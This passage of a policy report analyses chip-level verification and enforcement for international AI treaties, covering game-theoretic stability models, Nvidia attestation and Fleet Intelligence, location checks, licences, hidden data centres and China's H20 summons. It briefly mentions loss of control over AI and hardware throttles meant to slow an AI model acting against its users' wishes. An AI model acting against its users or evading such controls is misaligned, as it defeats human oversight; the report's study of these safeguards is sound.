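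However, technical progress can make a fixed rule useless within a few years. Rahman cites an estimate that the algorithms for training models become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after three years a limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit a model that needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the limit was set. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the threshold regularly, which is impossible if the threshold is built into the circuit. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) goes further and treats it as essential that decision-makers can change the rules without new hardware.

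Mistakes are also permanent, as with firmware that nobody can patch. A limit that is too strict may be as harmful as one that is too loose, because B would lose lawful uses of its chips and A could not restore them.

Cankaya's design avoids much of this conflict by fixing only the recording. The taps always hash traffic the same way, while the software in the checking room can change with the treaty. A could apply a new test to old records, so B would have to hide its violations from tests that did not yet exist. Both states would have to accept new software before it could be used on B's data. If they could not agree, A might be stuck with outdated tests, but B's chips would keep running.

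Unlike a tap, a link limit built into the chips slows a prohibited run even if A never learns about the run, and A needs no key. This could be valuable for a few years, especially against models too large for one group. After that, its value depends on training methods that its designers cannot foresee.

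## Models of which arrangement two rivals would keep

A state that accepts one of these designs may still try to cheat, depending on what it could gain and how quickly its rival could respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, includes a small game-theoretic model of this choice. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement, in which chips only report, would probably last longer than one that the chips enforce.

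### When cheating first pays

In the model, two rival states or blocs have agreed to limit AI development. Each can comply or secretly break the agreement. Once the other side discovers a violation, it also drops the limits, and the two race until one wins or a catastrophe harms both. The model has these quantities:

- Cooperation is worth 1 to each state.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, so U(W) = 2 means that a state values victory twice as much as cooperation.
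- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI. A catastrophe is worth 0, and so is losing the race.
- P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins if it was the first to defect. It is close to 0.5 if the other side notices at once, and rises with the length of the secret head start.

A state that cheats first can expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). Since cooperation is worth 1, it does better by staying in the agreement if

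U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The paper's main example has U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1. Since 1.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.35, the agreement holds if P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.74. A state would therefore need nearly three-to-one odds of winning to gain from cheating. An even race is worth only 1.35 × 0.5 = 0.675 to each state, so both prefer the agreement.

These inputs are judgements. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a U(W) between 2 and 10, while a state that mainly wanted to keep its position would have a U(W) near 1. For P(doom), the paper starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The paper assumes a higher figure because the survey question allowed for international coordination and the respondents probably left out wars between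 AI rivals.

| U(W) | P(doom) | Value of an even race | Agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.675 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.35 | 0.37 |

With U(W) = 2 and a 10% risk, even a small head start makes cheating worthwhile. With U(W) = 3, both states would rather race on equal terms than cooperate, and no monitoring system could change that.

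If the risk is high enough, even a state that is sure to win should stay in. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the condition gives P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W), or one third when U(W) is 1.5. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from its condition.) *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has an equivalent formula. If catastrophe is k times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). In the example, catastrophe lowers a state's utility by 1 and victory raises it by 0.5, so k is 2 and the threshold is again one third. The post describes a k of at least 9 as a conservative assumption, which would lower the threshold to 10% or less.

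When the condition holds, the game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if the other is likely to leave. Neither state gains by cheating while the other complies, but if one races, the other does best to race too. In the model, an agreement could therefore last, but the states might not reach one. If the condition fails but both states still prefer cooperation to an even race, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by cheating whether or not the other complies.

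### Speed of response

The two kinds of agreement differ mainly in P(W|D). If B violates a verification-based agreement, A can drop the limits too as soon as it finds out, so B's head start lasts only as long as the violation stays secret. If B instead escapes a ruleset, A's chips stay bound until A unlocks them too, which may take a long time.

Suppose the head start gives B a 60% chance of winning under the first agreement and 80% under the second. With the paper's other numbers, cheating is worth 1.35 × 0.6 = 0.81 under the first and 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 under the second. B would cheat only under the second agreement, the ruleset, although it looks stricter.

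This comparison leaves out the chance that B fails to unlock its chips. If failure has no consequences, B should try however small its chance of success, because it gets 1.08 if it succeeds and still gets 1 if it fails. If A discovers failed attempts and responds by leaving for an even race, B should try only if its chance of success is above about 80%. A ruleset therefore also needs inspectors who can recognise failed attempts. According to the paper, physical tampering will probably be slow and limited in scale, but a firmware flaw that would unlock very many chips at once can't be ruled out.

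Verification-based agreements leave the chips unrestricted, so if the agreement collapses, both states can immediately use their whole stock for the kinds of training they had banned. According to the paper, the resulting race would likely be extremely fast and dangerous. In the model, this danger makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes the outcome worse if a state cheats anyway.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, supports the emphasis on speed with a more detailed model of a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each before monitoring costs, while an undetected breakout is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1.0. If the chance of detection in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q, so a q of 32% is enough to deter it. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise argue that even far from perfect verification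 could make cooperation possible.

Gan's agreement does not last indefinitely, however. Both states keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster the later it started. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years of compliance. As the leader's time to discover a violation shrinks, it needs more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the baseline this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

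Gan also varies the time the leader needs to restart its programme after discovering a violation. A one-month delay shortens the agreement's life from 18.9 to 14.8 months, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9. The model does not include chip keys, but a state that first had to unlock its own chips would face this kind of delay. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the specific figures.

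### Decisive advantage within hours

The freedom to respond is worth little if A cannot respond in time. The flexHEG paper makes an exception for cases where B could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules briefly. P(W|D) would then approach 1, and cheating would be worth up to 1.35. In those cases, a ruleset that blocked the violation would be more stable than reports about it.

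With verification close to real time, B would have perhaps only hours to complete the decisive action. The April 2025 paper describes this as not particularly plausible. A fleet of 100,000 chips could exceed a training limit of 10^24 FLOP within three hours, as calculated earlier, but B would still have to turn the resulting model into a military or economic advantage before A responded.

The exception is broader if verification is slow. With monthly reports, B might have weeks. In Gan's model, monitoring at the minimum deterrent level at the start of the pause would take 31 months on average to discover a violation. If secret progress equal to six months at full speed would give one of two equally capable states a decisive lead, they could not begin an agreement at the model's baseline monitoring cost. If it took 12 months' worth, the agreement could last for 12.4 months. The case for enforcement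 therefore depends on the speed of monitoring as well as the speed of AI progress.

### Models in which both sides race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar condition from different assumptions. Two identical countries choose between cautious and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss from the added risk. Suppose a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%, and coming first is worth 1.5 more than coming second. Accelerating then brings an expected gain of 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and cooperation can be stable only if the loss from the added risk is larger.

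In a repeated version of the model, countries also earn returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Cooperation becomes easier if cautious development brings higher returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. A country that expected AGI very soon would have less reason to wait for those returns.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In its model, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure, and both countries cut safety work to the minimum. These results follow almost directly from the definition, because it leaves out catastrophe. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a series of race models could create conditions for cooperation.

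The models thus differ largely in how much weight they assume governments give to catastrophe, and no property of the chips can show which assumption is right. Governments that acknowledge the danger may still race. Tan uses a model of pre-emption in *The Suicide Region* to explain why the United States and China are accelerating investment even though they recognise that AGI could cause a global catastrophe.

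### Unequal rivals

The flexHEG model is symmetrical, but according to its paper, a state with a large lead may not want to join. If A would win an open race 80% of the time, racing is worth 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, more than cooperation is worth. A would join if it put P(doom) above about 17%, or if B offered concessions that raised the value of cooperation to A above 1.08.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the leader and the laggard separately. Each can pause or race, and a state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control over the AI. The paper describes four situations. Both states pause in "Safe Harmony", and both race in "Preemption". "Trust" is a stag hunt. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

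Under their formulas, the range for Subversion can be wide. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty about the technology is moderate, and the leader would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then pauses, even if the laggard races, once loss of control is at least 0.27 times as bad as victory is good. The laggard joins the pause only once it is at least 1.8 times as bad. Between these values, the laggard's chips are the ones that need close watching, even if the leader has many more.

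Roussel and colleagues find pre-emption most likely when the two rivals are nearly equal, because a small gain in speed can then decide the race. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader but six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

### Threats too dangerous to carry out

In the flexHEG model, a more dangerous race always makes the agreement more stable. According to the paper itself, this can't hold without limit, since a cheater with a commanding lead could give up some of it to reduce the danger. In Gan's model, an extremely dangerous race can also weaken the agreement, because A may prefer to let B get ahead rather than race too, which leaves B with no punishment to fear.

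Gan tests this with a scenario in which racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader's threat to restart is not credible at first, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, racing is safe enough to make the threat credible. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

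The flexHEG model leaves this out because it assigns defeat a value of 0, the same as catastrophe, so a betrayed state has nothing to lose by racing. The paper concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If a safe defeat were worth 0.4, for example, the highest tolerable P(W|D) in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.65, because losing would be less bad for the cheater.

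None of these models lets A respond by withholding a licence. That option would be an advantage of an enforcement key in a very dangerous race, because A could stop B's chips without restarting its own programme. It would work only if B had not already unlocked the chips.

### False alarms

Both the flexHEG model and Gan's assume that A never gets a false alarm. Real monitoring will produce some, and responding quickly deters cheating but leaves A less time to recognise a false alarm.

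Suppose A checks B's reports every week and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 41%. If any alarm ended the agreement and started an even race worth 0.675, the agreement's expected value would fall from 1 to about 0.87. B would then cheat if its chance of winning exceeded 0.64, down from 0.74. B might also cheat because it expected A to abandon the agreement by mistake.

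A could investigate for a month before responding, but this would give a real cheater another month. With an enforcement key, A could suspend B's licences during the investigation and restore them if B proved innocent. A suspension is easier to reverse than a race, though B would lose computing power each time A made a mistake.

### A rival's misuse of its key

The flexHEG model also leaves out the possibility that A uses an enforcement key against a compliant B in a crisis. In the following illustrative example, which uses invented probabilities, B is choosing between a signing-only agreement and one in which A also holds an enforcement key.

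Suppose B sees a 10% chance that A will break a signing-only agreement, and that enforcement would reduce this to 2%. If A cheated and had a 60% chance of winning, B's expected value would fall from 1 to 1.35 × 0.4 = 0.54, a loss of 0.46. Prevention is therefore worth

(0.10 − 0.02) × 0.46 ≈ 0.037.

Now suppose that A might shut down B's chips during an unrelated dispute, such as a naval blockade, and that B would lose 0.5 as a result. The expected loss from misuse outweighs the benefit of prevention if the probability of misuse is above 0.037 ÷ 0.5, or about 7%. B would have to be very confident that A would hold back in every crisis for as long as the agreement lasted.

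Prevention is worth much more if a violation would be decisive. Suppose A would be certain to win if it cheated, leaving B with nothing, and enforcement cut the chance of cheating from 30% to 2%. Prevention would then be worth 0.28, and B should accept the key unless the chance of its misuse was above 56%.

| Chance of a violation without and with enforcement | B's loss from a violation | B's loss from misuse | Misuse outweighs prevention above |
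|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 2% | 0.46 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% and 2% | 0.46 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 10% and 2% | 0.46 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 30% and 2% | 1 | 0.5 | 56% |

A may be able to win concessions from B just by threatening a shutdown. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), a study of trade crises, models coercion as a bargain in which the victim concedes half the difference between the political pressure on the two sides. If a shutdown would put pressure of 0.5 on B and 0.1 on A, B would concede 0.2. The threat would harm B less than a shutdown, but it may also be more likely, because A gains 0.2 and B's chips keep running. A strong public norm in B against giving in would reduce the concession.

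The risk of misuse also affects whether B would keep the agreement after joining. A 20% chance of losing 0.5 lowers the value of staying from 1 to 0.9, so B would cheat if its chance of winning exceeded 67%. A could also cheat in a new way, by locking B's chips and then starting to race. If this gave A a 90% chance of winning, it would be worth 1.35 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2 to A, more than cooperation. B could lock A's chips in return, but only if A had not found a way around B's key.

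B could reduce A's leverage by keeping some chips outside the licensing scheme. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, find that a dominant country's power over others rises disproportionately as it gets close to controlling the whole supply of an input. If the same holds for chip keys, even a modest reserve might protect B from most of the pressure. But the reserve would also weaken prevention. If B kept 20,000 of its 100,000 chips outside the scheme, they could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours at full speed.

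## What has been built, tested and rated

The models of treaty stability assume that chips can reliably issue reports or lock themselves. Companies already sell chips that sign reports, and some have sold processors with locked features or built-in speed limits. They designed these products for ordinary customers, and nobody has shown that any of them would withstand attack by a state that physically holds the chips. So far there are only designs, simulations and expert estimates for hardware that could.

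### Attestation on Nvidia's data-centre chips

Nvidia's attestation is the closest existing product to a signing-only key. In the current version, which Nvidia described in May 2026, software on the server sends the chip's signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail.

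| Part of the check | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Private key that signs the measurements | The chip itself, in the operator's building |
| Root key that certifies genuine chips | Nvidia |
| Reference values for correct firmware | Nvidia |
| Service that gives the verdict | Nvidia |
| Software that collects the measurements | The operator installs it, and Nvidia publishes its source code |

A pass doesn't show how much the chip has computed or for what purpose. If Nvidia is based in A and the chips are in B, B supplies the evidence and a company under A's laws judges it. A treaty between the two would need a verdict that doesn't depend on Nvidia alone.

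Nvidia can run this check on every chip in a large fleet, but it checks each chip separately. Confirming that thousands of chips carried out a declared training run would also require protecting the data that passes between them. In April 2026 Ansari still listed this as the main gap, because the confidential mode on Nvidia's chips did not support workloads on several chips at once. The claim about confidential mode comes from a 2025 paper by Petrie and colleagues, which also mentioned Nvidia's plans to add such support in the next generation, so it describes the H100 better than Nvidia's newer chips. Even if a newer chip can protect a job across one server, that would not cover a frontier training run, which uses hundreds or thousands of accelerators.

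The threat is also different, because Nvidia developed these features for cloud companies whose customers share machines. Ansari quotes a RAND warning that the features don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Researchers have also repeatedly found serious flaws in a similar technology, Intel's SGX, which protects code on its processors.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a free monitoring service for owners of its data-centre chips. The operator installs a small program on each server, and the program streams data on power, temperature, use and faults to Nvidia's cloud. The program is read-only, so it can't change the server's settings. The service checks the chips' integrity daily or on demand.

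Monitoring works on Nvidia's last three chip generations, Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so an H100 can send data on its health but gets no signed integrity check. Nvidia mentions signatures only for the integrity measurements. An operator with full control of a server might therefore be able to falsify the other figures, including those for how heavily the chips are used, so a treaty could not base compute accounting on them.

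Nvidia's chip-tracking service was optional for customers at first. Wccftech reported that it would show which country a chip was running in, and that Nvidia had already demonstrated the technology in private. Nvidia later reportedly required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

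On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool is meant to let them prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. Nvidia gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). The company will continue to visit customers' sites to check that chips are still there.

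The service covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, which is large for a signing-only scheme but only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI counted.

Nvidia can enforce the requirement without being able to switch off chips, because its customers want to buy more of them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, who said the company would install the tool if a promise to do so helped its customers get approval for chips. This pressure works on a company that depends on new deliveries, but it would work less well on a state that already had enough chips or could make its own.

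Tom's Hardware pointed out that the first reports did not make clear whether Nvidia could also disable a chip in a prohibited country. Wccftech reported in its headline that Nvidia had confirmed there was no kill switch. A program that only reads data is consistent with that assurance, but Nvidia also signs the chips' firmware, so a state would have to trust future updates as well.

### Location checks without a published trial

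Fleet Intelligence assesses a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

A signal travelling at the speed of light covers 32 km and back in about 0.2 milliseconds. To locate a chip to within 32 km, Nvidia would need a server close to the chip and a precise figure for the time the chip takes to answer. A circle of that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than the area of Luxembourg. That accuracy is enough to detect that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but it may not be enough to tell a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia.

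*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the more formal version of location verification, which uses signing keys and landmark servers. Manufacturers could add it through a firmware update, and it is one way to meet the requirements of the proposed US Chip Security Act. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years.

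There has been no public test with measured results. Outsiders have no error rate from Nvidia's private demonstration, and the 20-mile figure is an estimate of accuracy when nobody interferes. For a treaty, testers would have to place chips at known sites, let an opposing team try to disguise a move, and count both missed moves and false alarms.

### Locks that companies have sold

Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can lock part of a processor and sell the key later. Intel shipped some of its Xeon server processors with certain built-in accelerators switched off. To use one of these accelerators, a customer bought a licence, which software installed on that particular processor. RAND compared its offline licensing scheme for AI chips with this product, and Ansari cites the comparison.

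The mechanisms are comparable, but the stakes are higher under RAND's scheme. A customer who bought no licence from Intel still had a working processor, while a state without a licence under RAND's scheme would lose nearly all the use of its chips. Breaking Intel's lock would save the price of an extra feature, but a state that broke a treaty lock might gain a lead in AI, so it could justify spending far more on the attempt.

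Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining was closer to real enforcement, because it restricted cards against their owners' wishes. In 2021 miners were buying up graphics cards to earn Ethereum, a digital currency, leaving too few for gamers. Nvidia designed the GeForce RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while games ran normally. It linked the driver, the chip and the firmware so that owners could not easily remove the limit.

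Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter in a test driver it released, and mining software later restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

A data-centre chip could have stronger protection than this consumer product, but the miners and programmers who overcame the limiter had far fewer resources than a state. The limiter also had an easier task than a treaty rule would, because Ethereum mining repeats one known calculation, while developers can change how they train a model.

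### A simulated throttle for AI workloads

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, July 2026) describes a more selective design, meant to slow down an AI model that acts against its users' wishes without shutting down everything else on the chip. The throttles restrict the chip's memory instead of its processors, because language models constantly move large amounts of data.

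Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a detailed software simulation of Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. They changed ten properties of the memory system, cutting capacity or speed to as little as one-eighth of normal or lengthening delays up to eightfold. They then designed circuits for the four most suitable throttles.

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, then writes its answer one token at a time, and these two phases strain the memory differently. The table shows how much speed each phase lost at the strongest setting and how many flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) the throttle would add to the chip.

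| Throttle | Loss of speed on the prompt | Loss of speed on the answer | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the cache that all cores share | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay requests to that cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Limit how often the cache responds | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Limit access to the memory inside each core | 63% | 17% | None |

No single throttle slows both phases much, so a chip would need at least two. All four throttles together would add about 26,000 flip-flops. Even at 30 transistors per flip-flop, that is about 0.0015% of the A100's 54 billion transistors. Petrie's embedded off-switches would take up about 0.5% of an H100, but they include signature-checking circuits, which Ma and colleagues leave to other designs.

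The throttles switch on within a single clock cycle. The slowest of them then takes about 80,000 cycles to have its full effect, because old data stays in the cache until new data replaces it. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, this is about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which does not match its own figures.)

Ma and colleagues also ran six programs from scientific computing, graphics and data conversion, and the three cache throttles slowed all of them far less than the language model. Limiting the memory inside each core was also mostly selective, but it slowed one program that relies heavily on that memory, a grid calculation of the kind used to simulate waves. Switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything together. A state might find a selective throttle easier to accept than a complete lock, since its weather forecasts could continue during a dispute.

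The design has several gaps for use in a treaty. Ma and colleagues simulated only the use of finished models, but most of the proposed limits restrict training. Training might respond much like prompt processing, since both consist largely of big matrix calculations, but nobody has tested this. Ma and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot alter the chip's circuits, which may be reasonable for a misbehaving AI model but not for a state with a semiconductor laboratory.

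An 80% loss of speed also leaves a large cluster powerful. With each chip running at one-fifth of 10^15 FLOP per second, 10,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in just under six days instead of 28 hours, and 100,000 chips would take 14 hours. The throttle would give A more time to respond but would not prevent the run.

The slowdown also needs a trigger, and Ma and colleagues suggest either a detector on the chip, which would require progress in understanding how models work, or a signed command from a trusted authority. Whoever signed that command would hold an enforcement key. Because B could block the command, a treaty version would need expiring licences instead.

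### Expert ratings and time estimates

Ansari's review rates each of its 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems exist, and "near-term" means that the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" mechanisms have no clear way to be built. Ansari based the ratings on published literature and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

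Cloud billing records, measurements of power use, export controls and physical inspections can be deployed now. The mechanisms that would matter most for a treaty are much less mature. Counting FLOP on the chip, proving how a model was trained, flexHEG and hardware off-switches all still need R&D. Joint control of training runs by several states is speculative.

Fixed link limits inside the chip are also rated speculative. Ansari notes that the literature offered no figures for a limit that would stop frontier training but permit other uses. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment provides some, but only from four chips. Limits in the cables between groups of chips are rated near-term.

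A mechanism can be rated highly without being shown to work against someone who is trying to cheat. For example, Ansari considers software that recognises AI training deployable because it has reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But those results came from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software on workloads that an operator had disguised. No published study has measured how often other computing would be misidentified as AI training from power readings.

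Ansari also doubts one of the more detailed estimates, Petrie's allowance of about 40,000 transistors for each off-switch block. Ansari thinks this is tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure or disturb the circuit. Smartcards and payment terminals need considerable extra space for such protection.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how long various mechanisms would take to design and introduce. The table lists some of their estimates beside Ansari's ratings.

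| Mechanism | Ansari, April 2026 | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Currently deployable | Immediately, if states grant access |
| Registry of chips and their owners | Near-term | Less than 1 year |
| Location checks based on signal delay | Near-term | 2–4 years |
| Operating licences | Require R&D if hardware enforces them | 1–3 years for firmware licences on current chips |
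| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | 2–5 years |

These estimates assume political determination comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call this assumption very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. No treaty effort of that kind has begun, so the two years since the estimates were made don't prove them wrong. Fleet Intelligence arrived sooner than they estimated for location checks, but their estimate was for a check that could withstand a state's attempts to defeat it. They were unsure whether current chips could protect their private keys from physical attack.

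They make a similar distinction for licences. A firmware licence on current chips would very probably not be secure against a state, but it might work if inspectors also installed security cameras. Much of the assurance would then come from the cameras and from people with access to the building. Their report repeatedly argues that inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

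The two reviews broadly agree, but they rely on many of the same earlier papers, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement between independent reviews would. Ansari also cites CNAS's estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the world's chips to have them. If the work had begun in April 2026, states could have started relying on the mechanisms sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then, chip production may be spread across more companies, which would make it harder for states to get the hardware into every new chip.

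### What eight treaty proposals include

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and recorded which mechanisms each includes. The table gives the totals for controls on known chips.

| Mechanism | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | 7 |
| Inspections at short notice or on suspicion | 6 |
| Limits on bandwidth or delay between chips | 5 |
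| Verification on the chip | 4 |
| Verification by devices outside the chip | 4 |
| Kill switches | 4 |
| Offline licences in firmware | 3 |

Six of the eight proposals include a kill switch or a licence, and so some form of enforcement key. The other two, by Wasil and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues, concentrate on verification. Only Scher and Thiergart include on-chip verification, licences, kill switches and bandwidth limits together, and their report surveys options without recommending all of them for one treaty.

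The totals therefore show what researchers have considered, not how strongly they support it. The proposals are also not independent, since two of them share an author, Scher. Still, nearly all of them include inspectors, who could start work now, while enforcement by the chips depends on hardware that does not exist.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that states could control the chips they know about even without such hardware. In their model regime, every AI chip is in a monitored facility where inspectors have continuous access. If doubts remained, the operator could cut the power to the whole building from a single point. This off-switch is crude, but it needs no cryptographic key and works on chips of any age. The regime would, however, be far more intrusive for B than signed reports.

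### Hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks for states: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden existing chips. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as violations require less computing.

Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because they need large and distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel. The equipment for a site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container.

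Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 known data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

These small sites matter if the treaty limit is low. At 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and the 100 in the container would reach it in about ten months. According to figures in Ansari's review, BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than half the proposed limit. Training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than one-sixtieth of the level at which satellite detection is reliable.

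A higher limit makes the search easier. Two of the eight proposals would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach that level, so a state would have to hide a much larger site to get there in a useful time. But Koopmanschap and Barten believe that if a state tried seriously to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, others could not rule out its existence.

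The threshold of 10,000 chips is based on a single analysis of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Defectors and whistleblowers could also help, although a small site employs fewer people who might talk.

Unlike signing-only keys, licences could solve this problem, but only for chips built or retrofitted with a secure lock. The millions of chips already in use have none.

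## How China, the United States and chipmakers have responded

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20 AI chip. Qian (2025), in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*, describes the H20 as designed for the Chinese market. China was in B's position because it was using chips from a company subject to its rival's laws. The dispute is evidence of what a state in that position objects to, though China also had commercial reasons to object.

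### The H20 summons

The idea of tracking chips came from Washington. On 8 May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to verify their location. In July the US government's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks to ensure that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern".

On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security posted a general warning on the messaging service WeChat. It said foreign manufacturers might have built backdoors into chips, devices or software and could use them to switch on cameras and microphones or to collect data and send it back. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive positions use Chinese chips and operating systems.

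The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia ten days later. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

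The regulator based its case on what Americans had said they wanted to do and were able to do. It named none of these experts and described no test of an H20. Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening, telling a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

That denial is hard to prove. Nvidia could show the regulator its source code, but this would not rule out a hidden circuit that can disable the chip. The denial also applied only to the chips as they were then, not to future firmware.

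A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Losing the Chinese market would cost Nvidia far more. The same regulator opened a formal security review of Micron, an American memory chipmaker, in March 2023 and ruled in May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. The H20 summons was not a formal review, but according to Geopolitechs, one was likely if Washington kept pushing location checks and Nvidia failed to convince the regulator.

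### China's objection to location tracking

China objected to location tracking as well as remote shutdown. Had it objected only to shutdown, signing-only keys might have escaped the objection. The regulator mentioned tracking twice and shutdown once, and the American proposals it was reacting to were mainly about location. TRT World (2025) and the state news agency Xinhua, in China Daily (2025), also report that the regulator named both functions. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) linked the summons to Cotton's bill, which it described as a location-verification measure. Geopolitechs considered the American location plans the regulator's key reason for getting involved.

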